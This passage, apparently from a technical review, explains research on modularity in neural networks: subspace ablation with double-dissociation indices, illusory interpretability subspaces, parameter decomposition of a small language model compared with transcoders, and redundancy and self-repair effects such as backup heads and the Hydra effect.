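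Shared motifs also helped networks learn new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed for the anti memory task, then trained only the weights from the input that identified the new task. These networks learned the anti memory task about as well as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Csordás and colleagues had found little such reuse in their arithmetic networks, possibly because their two additions had separate inputs and outputs, whereas Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all shared the same ones.

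In tanh networks, the same groups of tasks had similar patterns of activity, but the activity was spread over more neurons. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that these networks also have clusters, but that the clusters don't line up with single neurons. They attributed the difference to the need to keep computations that would interfere with each other in perpendicular subspaces. If neurons' activity can't be negative, two patterns of activity are perpendicular only when no neuron is active in both, which favours separate groups of neurons. This may not be the full explanation, because the 2019 networks also formed few clusters with a version of tanh cut off at zero.

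Driscoll and colleagues describe lesions only in a softplus network. Their evidence about tanh networks comes from similarities in activity, which do not show that one computation can fail while another survives.

### Learning where to cut

Saha and colleagues tested that directly with the three families of transformation introduced at the start: reorderings of the neurons, rotations, and invertible maps with a limit on how unevenly they stretch space. In each case, a matrix Q maps the activations to a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder.

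For recurrent networks, they trained Q together with two new linear readouts, one per block, to minimise

(error on task A from block A) + (error on task B from block B) + (penalty that keeps Q within its family).

This objective rewards each block for containing enough information to do its own task. It does not directly penalise a block for containing information about the other task. To test the result, Saha and colleagues ran the original network on new trials and deleted one block at every time step. They summarised the damage in a double-dissociation index,

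DDI = max(0, min(*s*_A, *s*_B) − max(*c*_A, *c*_B)),

where *s*_A is the accuracy lost on task A when block A is deleted, and *c*_A is the accuracy lost on task A when block B is deleted. The index takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the larger of the two side effects. A perfect double dissociation approaches 1.

The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. It compared the task of responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with the task of reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. A neuron counted as specialised if its activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. In the softplus network, 74% of neurons were specialised, compared with only 30% in the tanh network.

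| How the blocks were chosen | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned reordering of the neurons raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. Saha and colleagues could not separate the two tasks well with any selection of neurons they tried, but they could by deleting subspaces. The separation was still weaker in the tanh network than in the softplus network. A random response counts as correct about 20% of the time, so the index could rise much above 0.8 only if deletion made the network worse than guessing.

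In the softplus network, the invertible map scored slightly below the rotation, even though every rotation is also an invertible map. The search evidently does not always find the best split, so a low score can mean that the search failed.

### Tasks that share a computation

Saha and colleagues chose the main pair of tasks because the two share no computation. They also tested two pairs of tasks that do share computation. In the first pair, both tasks require comparing two stimuli, but one adds a delay between them. In the second, both require the same comparison, but one also requires ignoring a distracting input. Across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, the best index for an invertible map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

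These failures are useful evidence that the method does not separate every pair of tasks it is given. They also limit the main result. Saha and colleagues report three of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 tasks, so it is unclear how many the method could separate.

A modular network can still have a low index. Suppose a network has one module for comparing stimuli and another for remembering them. Deleting the comparison module harms both the immediate and the delayed task, while deleting the memory module harms only the delayed one. This perfectly modular network has an index of 0. The motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found would produce this pattern, because they serve steps that several tasks share rather than whole tasks.

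Other experiments also suggest that related tasks share subspaces. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of economic decision. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular one for the fifth, which presented its options in sequence and required memory. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found that the brains of monkeys trained on three related tasks represented relevant information in the same subspaces across tasks.

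### Information that a network does not need

In another experiment, Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a task in which each trial shows noisy evidence about both motion and colour. A further input tells the network which of the two to report. Neither reorderings nor rotations separated the two decisions, whatever the size of the blocks. Invertible maps did:

| Block deleted | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
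|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The smaller intended effect is a 31-point loss on colour and the larger side effect is a 4-point loss, which gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37, and 0.28 is not as low as it seems beside the other tanh network's 0.47. Deleting the motion block reduces accuracy on motion decisions almost to the level of guessing.

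The remainder matters about equally for both decisions. It may contain steps used in both decisions or spare copies of information from the two blocks. The network therefore has two fairly separate parts and a shared part that both decisions depend on.

Methods that only look for information can mislead, because in the same networks a direction can evidently carry information about a task even when the network can do the task without it. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its quantity, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The dissociation reached its full strength only when each block had about 15 dimensions.

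### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in models trained by others. In image models, one subspace was meant to capture content (what a picture shows and how it is arranged) and the other style (its colours, textures and artistic manner). In language models, one was meant to capture meaning and the other syntax.

These models had no pair of tasks with separate readouts, so Saha and colleagues trained Q by contrastive learning, which makes chosen pairs of inputs similar within a block. For an image *x* and the content block, the loss is

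−log [e^(*s*(*x*, *x*⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*(*x*, *x*ⱼ)/τ)].

Here *s* is the similarity of two images within the block, *x*⁺ shows the same scene in another style, the *x*ⱼ are other images used for comparison, and τ is a constant. The style block has a similar loss, in which *x*⁺ shows a different scene in the same style. For sentences, the matching pairs were paraphrases for the meaning block and sentences with the same grammatical template for the syntax block.

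The image test used 100 scenes, each in 100 styles. For every image, Saha and colleagues found the 99 nearest neighbours within each block. The style ratio in the table is how many times more often the neighbours share the image's style in the style block than in the content block. The content ratio is the same measure with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The language scores measure how much worse the wrong block is at retrieving a matching sentence, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (it never finds the match). The image results come from Swin Base, an image transformer, and the language results from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

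| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Bounded invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other image models showed the same progression. The main exceptions were the ResNets, where even the invertible map barely separated style from content. For ResNet-50, both ratios were about 1.2. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share many words, so some of the language models' success with meaning may come from vocabulary.

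These results are much weaker evidence of modules than those from the recurrent networks. The paper's abstract reports that content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation", but its methods section describes only retrieval for these models, and its discussion leaves tests of behaviour to future work. Retrieval shows that a block contains one kind of information and little of another, but a network may not depend on that information, as the motion and colour directions showed. A double dissociation in an image model would require deleting the content block and finding that the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures, then deleting the style block and finding the reverse.

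Saha and colleagues also found that the style block predicted activity in early areas of human visual cortex better than the content block did, and that the content block was better for later areas. This supports their labels for the blocks, but it too is evidence about what information the blocks contain rather than what the image model uses.

### Whether the search creates what it finds

A flexible search can produce an apparent module, as the masks trained on random networks showed. Some of Saha and colleagues' choices favour separation. Every 100 passes through the data, they estimated how selectively the current blocks would damage the two tasks, and at the end they kept the version with the best estimate. The indices of 0.47 and 0.70 for invertible maps are best cases, because they match the highest values found across all block sizes and stretching limits.

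As controls for the motion and colour networks, they generated 100 random maps per network with the same amounts of stretching as the learned map but different orientations. The average index was 0.0009 for these random maps and 0.010 for new maps trained on shuffled answers, compared with 0.261 for the maps trained on the real answers. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin Base likewise left both ratios close to 1.

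Another control tested the method on handwritten digits in 100 styles. An image's exact content determines the digit it shows, so separating the two should be impossible, and the method failed to do it. It still separated content from style on the same images.

These controls show that flexibility alone is not enough to produce a separation. But shuffled labels give the blocks no consistent information to capture, so that control can't show whether the network uses the information found with the real labels. The controls don't include an untrained network, which would show how much of the separation comes from the inputs and architecture. In some of the image experiments, the limit on stretching was also loose, and the learned map stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others. Saha and colleagues report that separation did not depend on such extreme maps.

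Even an intervention that changes a network's behaviour can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a two-dimensional example. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 0) on prompt 1 and (−1, 0) on prompt 2, and the next layer uses only the second number. Then the first number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is 0 on both prompts.

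An experimenter now replaces the component of prompt 2's activations along (1, 1)/√2 with its value from prompt 1, which gives (0, 1). The next layer reads 1 instead of 0, so the output can change as if the model used this layer to distinguish the prompts. But replacing the whole layer's activations with (1, 0) would have no effect, because the next layer would still read 0. The intervention turned a difference in the first coordinate, which the next layer doesn't read, into a change in the second, which is normally 0.

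Deleting a direction can have the same effect. Removing the component along (1, 1)/√2 from (−1, 0) leaves (−½, ½), so the next layer again receives a signal it would never normally get. The network may then fail at a task because of this disturbance, even though it never used the deleted direction for that task.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the names task, where a model must work out who received the ring. They used optimisation to search for directions along which replacing the activation changes the model's answer. In one MLP layer, they found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are probably common in MLP layers, because many directions in the space of a layer's neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output.

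The risk should be smaller in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, because their training objective rewards blocks for carrying information rather than for changing the network's output. A disturbance would also have to harm one task and spare the other in each of the two deletions. But the index alone can't rule out such a disturbance.

Researchers can check a direction by removing the part of it that doesn't affect the output of later weights and testing whether the intervention still works. They can also trace how earlier components write to the direction and later ones read from it. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction for the positions of the names, in the residual stream. Experiments on the surrounding mechanism confirmed that the model uses it. They knew where to look because other researchers had already worked out the circuit by hand.

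## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

Deleting a direction from a layer's activations removes the result of a computation but not the weights that produced it. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into a sum of parameter components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Each component may then correspond to a single mechanism.

### Writing a matrix as a sum

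Recent versions of the method split each weight matrix W separately:

W = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

When activations **x** reach the matrix, component *c* adds (**v**_c · **x**)**u**_c to the output. It reads one direction, **v**_c, and writes to one direction, **u**_c, so it is a rank-one matrix. Δ is the part of the original matrix that the components leave out. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the components can capture mechanisms in superposition. The method's developers call the components subcomponents and sometimes group them into larger components that span several matrices, but they found that most made sense without grouping.

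The output layer of the first four-neuron network shows what counts as a good split. Splitting its weights by task gives one component for answer A and another for answer B, but every input needs both. Splitting them by neuron gives one component for the connections from n₃ and another for those from n₄. Each input needs only one of these, because n₃ is active only when *a* and *b* agree and n₄ only when they differ. The method would therefore favour the split by neuron, even though its components do not match the two tasks.

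### Four requirements

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) require a decomposition to have four properties. The components should sum to the network's weights, and only a few should be needed on any input. Any set of components that includes the needed ones should be enough to produce the output. Each component should also be simple.

To enforce these properties, a separate network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the component there. An importance of 0 means that someone could remove all or part of the component without changing the output. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each component by a strength

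*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A needed component always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can have any strength from zero to full.

| Requirement | How training enforces it |
|---|---|
| The components sum to the weights | A penalty on the squared entries of Δ |
| Few are needed on any input | A penalty on the sum of *g*^*p* at each token |
| Any set with the needed ones suffices | A penalty on the difference between the original outputs and those with strengths *m* |
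| Each is simple | The rank-one form, and an extra penalty on components that many tokens need |

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the second penalty approaches a count of the needed components. Without the third penalty, the importances could all fall to zero.

A rank-one matrix can sometimes combine two unrelated mechanisms. Some components in early decompositions did one thing when **v** · **x** was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. The extra penalty on a component is its total importance *s* over a batch of text, multiplied by log₂(1 + *s*). For one component needed on eight tokens, the penalty is 8 log₂ 9, or about 25. For two components needed on four tokens each, the total is about 19, so the penalty favors splitting the mechanisms.

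### Why every combination has to work

Removing all the unneeded components at once and checking that the output stays the same is not enough to validate a decomposition. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 3, and the training data contain three inputs. A useless decomposition could give each input its own component of 3 and add a fourth component of −6, so that the four sum to 3. On the first input, an experimenter could keep only the first component and still get the right output. Each input would seem to need one component in four, although the network has only one mechanism.

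However, if the experimenter removes only the −6, the weight becomes 9 and the output is three times too large. The false split fails once someone tries other combinations of parts. Braun and colleagues describe a general version of this false split, a lookup table with one component for every training example, which someone could build without examining the network.

Explanations that pass the stricter test can also be combined. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should explain the output on both. Passing a test that only removes all the other components at once doesn't guarantee this.

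Testing other combinations of components changed the results of an experiment on a small language model. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues first searched for a small set of components without such tests, and found six that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 on their own. Some carried the information that a princess is female, and others that "lost" is often followed by a pronoun. But when an optimiser chose the most damaging strengths for the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included such tests kept 150 components, and the most damaging strengths still lowered the probability to 0.443.

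The six components are enough for the prediction, but the model also relies on others, including some that suppress competing words. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers use masks to find subnetworks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a longer edition of the paper, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues consider it very unlikely that masks like those of Csordás and colleagues would pass such a test.

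### From toy models to a language model

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey have worked on all three versions of the method. The attribution-based version, from January 2025, used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input. It then ran the network with only the *k* most important components and trained them to reproduce the original output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list several faults in this version. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to choose *k* in advance, usually without knowing the right value. The method recovered known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

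The stochastic version, from June 2025, replaced these features with rank-one components, learned importances and random values of *r*. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier researchers' toy models and in two harder ones.

For language models, random values of *r* proved too weak a test because they seldom include the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained this way could look sound on average, yet some values of *r* made the model's outputs worse than random outputs. In May 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and their collaborators published the adversarial version. It trains with both random values of *r* and values that a second optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

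They applied it to a language model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, judging by its listed dimensions, which is roughly eight times as many as the model it analyses. It also reads the whole text, including tokens after the one whose importances it is predicting. Such a powerful predictor might find sets of components that work by accident, which is another reason to test many combinations.

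### How well the parts reproduce the model

Braun and colleagues split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text using only the components, without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the intact model had needed to predict text equally well.

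| Components kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones in full, others at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the needed components raises the error (an average negative log-probability, as before) by 0.23, so the model typically gives the right token about 20% less probability. Most of its text changes little, but the reduced model loses the last improvements in prediction, which take most of a model's training.

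The table also shows that the weights the components leave out account for only 0.01 of the loss. Nearly all the rest comes from removing components that the importance network had marked as unneeded. These components evidently make small contributions that add up, and those contributions could be the part of the computation that is spread too thinly to divide. Braun and colleagues reply that importance is a matter of degree, and propose that future versions offer a range of descriptions, from short and rough to long and accurate. For comparison, they cite an earlier study in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with sparse features reduced its performance to that of a model given 10% of the training, but they caution that such percentages are hard to compare across models.

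The results are worse when an optimiser chooses the strengths of the unneeded components. Braun and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded components therefore destroy the model's predictions.

Even real mechanisms could fail this test, so not all of this damage is evidence against the decomposition. In the theory of superposition, inactive mechanisms add noise that mostly cancels. Suppose 400 of them each add or subtract 0.01 at random, for a typical total of 0.2. If an optimiser removes every mechanism that subtracts, the remaining 200 or so add up to 2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore required the optimiser to use the same values of *r* for all 128 texts in a batch, so it could not tune them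 to the noise in one text. The figures above include this restriction.

Braun and colleagues believe much better robustness is possible, but they have no firm answer to how much a decomposition needs. They suggest asking whether people would realistically use the combinations that break it to study or edit the model. This is reasonable for practical work, but it leaves no agreed threshold for robustness, the requirement that separates a real decomposition from a lookup table.

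### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is the transcoder, a wide layer that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer while keeping few of its own neurons active. When Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either their components or transcoders, the components gave more accurate predictions for the same number of active parts, however they counted the parts. But the comparison favoured the components, because they were trained to preserve the final output, while each transcoder was trained separately to imitate one layer.

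Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the comparison with transcoders trained on the final output, and the components' advantage disappeared. During training, some of these transcoders received the original model's activations, and others received activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. With 16 active parts per layer, the best transcoders trained on original activations increased the prediction error by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the components. But when the researchers gave either kind of transcoder the other kind of input, the error rose by between 1.6 and 3.5. The components, counting every one with an importance above 0, increased the error by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition they tested.

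The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the layers. Their parts also split into narrower ones when the transcoders were given more neurons. In a small transcoder, 57.0% of the parts had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times larger, compared with 2.7% of parameter components after the same eightfold increase. This suggests that the number of parameter components in use depends on the model rather than on how many are available.

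### Mechanisms that span attention heads

Most of the circuit comparisons discussed earlier treated each attention head as a unit. A parameter component can span all the heads in a layer. To decide how much the current token should attend to an earlier one, each head compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from the earlier one. The matrices that produce the queries for all six heads are stacked, so a query component's **u** vector has a separate stretch of numbers for each head, and so does a key component's. If **x** and **y** are the activations for the current and earlier tokens, one query component and one key component together add

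(**v**_query · **x**)(**u**_query · **u**_key)(**v**_key · **y**)

to the attention score in a given head. The middle factor uses only that head's stretch of the two vectors. The full score is the sum over all such pairs, leaving aside an adjustment for the distance between the tokens.

In the model's second layer, one pair of query and key components accounts for much of the attention to the immediately preceding tokens. The effect is strongest in one head, but the pair also has substantial weights in others. When Braun and colleagues removed the pair's query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, whereas removing most other query components hardly changed the average attention pattern. On individual texts, subtracting the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

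Another query component in the same layer is needed mainly on verbs such as "is" and "seems" when they follow "it" or "there". Most of its weight is in a single head. So a mechanism may be spread over several heads or concentrated in one, and a head may contribute to several mechanisms. Overlap in heads, like overlap in layers, is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism.

A part with a clear job can still be used at nearly every token. In the pair that attends to recent tokens, the model needs the query component at 96.7% of tokens and the key component at 99.8%.

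### Removing and editing single components

Changing single components tests whether they are causal modules. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. When Braun and colleagues removed two MLP components, this fell to 0.046, and the probability of other closing symbols, such as ")", rose. The model apparently still represented that something needed closing, but no longer which kind of bracket it was.

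The researchers also edited a component by hand. Several components in the third MLP layer are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly active when the same character appears elsewhere. In one of these components, they replaced **u** with a vector pointing in the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

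The edit worked with limited side effects, but ordinary training could do better. Braun and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. A selective edit therefore doesn't require knowing the model's components, so a successful one is only modest evidence that the components are real. The researchers also say they deliberately picked a task with a few dedicated components, so a behaviour chosen at random would be a harder test.

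### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calls the general approach "linear", because it assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. Adding weights is not the same as adding computations, however. Suppose one mechanism uses weight *a*₁ in one layer and *b*₁ in the next, and another uses *a*₂ and *b*₂. If their weights add up, two layers without any nonlinear function between them compute

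(*b*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₁ + *a*₂)*x* = *b*₁*a*₁*x* + *b*₂*a*₂*x* + *b*₁*a*₂*x* + *b*₂*a*₁*x*.

The last two terms belong to neither mechanism. In a wide network they can vanish, if each mechanism is unaffected by the directions that the other writes to. Nonlinear neurons create further interactions. For example, if two components contribute 2 and −3 to a neuron that sets negative sums to zero, the neuron outputs 0, although the first component alone would make it output 2. If too much of a network's computation comes from such interactions, a neat split of its weights may not divide the computation neatly.

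Braun and colleagues argue that their approach assumes less than transcoders do, because any combination of components is a possible setting of the original network's weights. The description therefore keeps the original network's architecture, but the network's mechanisms may still not be additive pieces of its weights.

Their better reply relies on the requirement that unneeded components be removable. If an unneeded component interacted strongly with a needed one, changing the unneeded one's strength would alter the output, which training penalises. They therefore suspect that training favours components with few interactions. But this argument covers only interactions with unneeded components. Needed components always keep their full strength, so nothing in the training discourages the 200 or so needed at a given token from interacting with one another.

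To see how much components interact, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how often pairs of them contribute strongly to the same MLP neurons at the same token. Most pairs overlapped little. Many of the large overlaps were between components that the researchers had grouped together, or involved a few components that overlapped with nearly everything. The second MLP layer had especially many large overlaps, and the researchers suspect that something is wrong with its decomposition. They call the measure crude, and it does not show how much any interaction affects the output. Their diagrams of how components influence one another also reduce each influence to a single number. A full explanation would have to give the function by which the components combine, which the researchers say they have not yet done.

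### Settings and scale

The results depend on the settings. Bushnaq and colleagues list six that usually need adjusting for a new model, and the penalty on importance is among the most sensitive. If it is too strong, the components reproduce the model poorly, and if it is too weak, too many count as needed. The figure of 205 components per token therefore reflects a particular compromise between using few components and reproducing the model accurately, not a fixed property of the model. Runs that differed only in their random starting point also found only partly similar components. The number of components available matters much less. When the researchers varied it from half to four times the usual number, about as many were in use.

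The model is also very small. The smallest model in which Han and colleagues compared language and reasoning has about 360 times as many parameters. A four-layer model can close brackets and choose pronouns, but it has few of the abilities that make people want to explain larger models. Braun and colleagues hope to scale up the method with better optimisers and importance networks, and expect that parts of it may need rethinking. So far, all these results come from the method's developers.

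### Whether success tests the premise

Braun and colleagues "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms, or at least not all to the same extent, on every input. They write that nobody could otherwise divide a network into separable functional units. Their training method pushes the importances towards zero whatever the network, so a short list of needed components is partly a consequence of the method.

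The list could be even shorter. For any single activation vector **x**, some rank-one matrix gives exactly the same output as W. One custom-made component per matrix, or 24 per token, would therefore reproduce the model perfectly on any given text, so needing only 205 is not by itself evidence of modularity. The result is informative because the same 10,000 or so components are used for all texts, and because the model is supposed to work with any combination of the unneeded ones.

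Nothing guarantees that such a set exists. If every input relied on all of a network's weights in ways that could not be separated into a sum of parts, training would have to mark most components as needed or accept large errors. Researchers can therefore test the premise, but only if they consider the number of needed components together with the error and the robustness to different combinations of ablations. Results from the language model partly support the premise. The model still predicts text fairly well when ordinary ablation removes about 98% of the components in use, but the most damaging combinations of ablations show that the list of needed components is incomplete.

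The clearest evidence against the premise would be a list of components that kept growing as researchers reduced the error and improved the optimiser that looks for damaging combinations. If the list came to include most of the components on nearly every input, there would be little left to study separately. In the princess example, the list grew from six components to 150, which is a step in that direction, though 150 is still a small part of the model.

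Such a failure could also mean that the search was poor. To tell the difference, researchers could run the same search on networks of similar size into which they had built known mechanisms. An untrained copy of the model would also be a useful control, as with learned masks, because its random weights might split just as well.

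## Redundancy and compensation when a part is removed

Most of the methods described so far measure a part's importance by how much the network's performance drops when the part is removed. That drop can be much smaller than the part's contribution, because another part may do the same job, or later parts may behave differently once it is gone.

### Copies and substitutes

Biologists distinguish two ways a system can survive losing a part. In a redundant system, several identical elements perform the same function, while in a degenerate system, elements with different structures do. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, separated the two because structurally different elements may produce different outputs in other contexts, whereas identical elements never do. The genetic code is degenerate because different three-letter sequences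 can specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argued that degeneracy is found throughout biology, from genes and cells to populations.

A language model could be degenerate in how it chooses a verb after "These keys". One component might detect the plural from the noun and another from the word "these", and either would lead to "are". The two look like copies on this prompt, but only the first works on "The keys" and only the second works on "These sheep". An experiment that uses a single sentence template therefore can't distinguish degeneracy from redundancy.

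Degeneracy fits best somewhere between the modular and distributed extremes. According to the review *Degeneracy*, Tononi and colleagues found that neural network models with more degeneracy were also more complex, meaning their parts were both specialised and integrated. Complexity was low when neurons fired independently or all fired together.

### Two parts that each look useless

Removing parts one at a time can miss both redundancy and degeneracy. For example, if components A and B each output 1 and the network's answer is the larger of the two, removing either one alone leaves the answer at 1.

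| Components removed | Answer | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a network needs at least one of two components, A and B, to produce an answer. Removing either one alone has no effect, so each scores 0. A procedure that tests components in turn and deletes each one that scores 0 would delete whichever of the two it tested first and keep the other, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of testing.

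Neuroscientists faced the same problem. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts that researchers long regarded damage to a region as the best evidence that the region was necessary for a function. Once they accepted that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, they had to consider that a function may have no single region that is both necessary and sufficient. According to *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, a hallmark of degenerate systems is that only particular combinations of damage produce a deficit.

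Testing combinations of parts quickly takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for compensation by removing one part and measuring how later parts change.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Kevin Wang and colleagues first observed the effect in 2022, while working out the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the names task. When they disabled the mover heads, which normally copy the recipient's name into the answer, other heads in the same or later layers, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name. The negative name movers, which lower the name's score, also weakened.

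Later experiments suggest that the backup heads are less of a special reserve than they seemed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that these heads also copy names on ordinary text, with nothing disabled. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the regular movers read, the backup heads started copying names too. Both kinds of head apparently respond to the same signal that a name is needed. In the names task, the regular movers come earlier and may remove that signal before the backup heads can act on it.

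Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the backup behaviour, because disabling random neurons throughout training favours learning substitutes for them. This explanation was tested on a larger model trained without dropout.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes after ablating the layer, in this case by replacing its output with values from another prompt, and letting all later layers respond.

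For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Other later attention layers hardly changed, but many later MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the top answer, lowered it less.

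At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, and they only partly restored it at every layer after the thirteenth. Attention layers were more important after early ablations, but at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the score less. At that layer, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

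DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so compensation doesn't require dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model would compensate for a kind of damage that never occurs in use. They speculate that components sometimes break by accident during training, which would make substitutes useful at that stage, but they did not test this.

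They also gave a small example in which compensation has two quite different causes. A component outputs *x*, which normally equals the input *u*, and a later component adds *f* to it:

*y* = *x* + *f*.

If *f* is always −*x*, the later component cancels the earlier one's output, and *y* is 0 whether or not *x* is present. If *f* is 0 while *x* equals *u* but becomes *u* when *x* is missing, the later component is a true substitute, and *y* is always *u*. Removing *x* leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although in the second the later component acts only after the removal.

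### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample, and removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one attention head at a time, in several families of models. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and a million tokens of the text it was trained on. They replaced each head's output with its value on unrelated text and calculated

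repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair by the rest of the network is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

On average, the model partly made up for the removal of many heads in its later layers, but the amount of repair varied too much for Rushing and Nanda to give an overall share. They say a simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, would conflict with their data. Even for the same head, repair ranged from almost none on some tokens to so much on others that the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token was a poor predictor of the damage from removing the head there.

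Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which magnifies everything that is left. If nothing else changes,

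change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

If a token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head raises S/S′ to only 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss, without any other component taking over the head's job. Normalisation scales up all tokens' scores by the same factor, which can make the model more confident but leaves their ranking essentially unchanged.

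This effect depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where the head mattered most. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they used values from other text, 99% when they used the head's average, and 100% when they used zero. For another head in that layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

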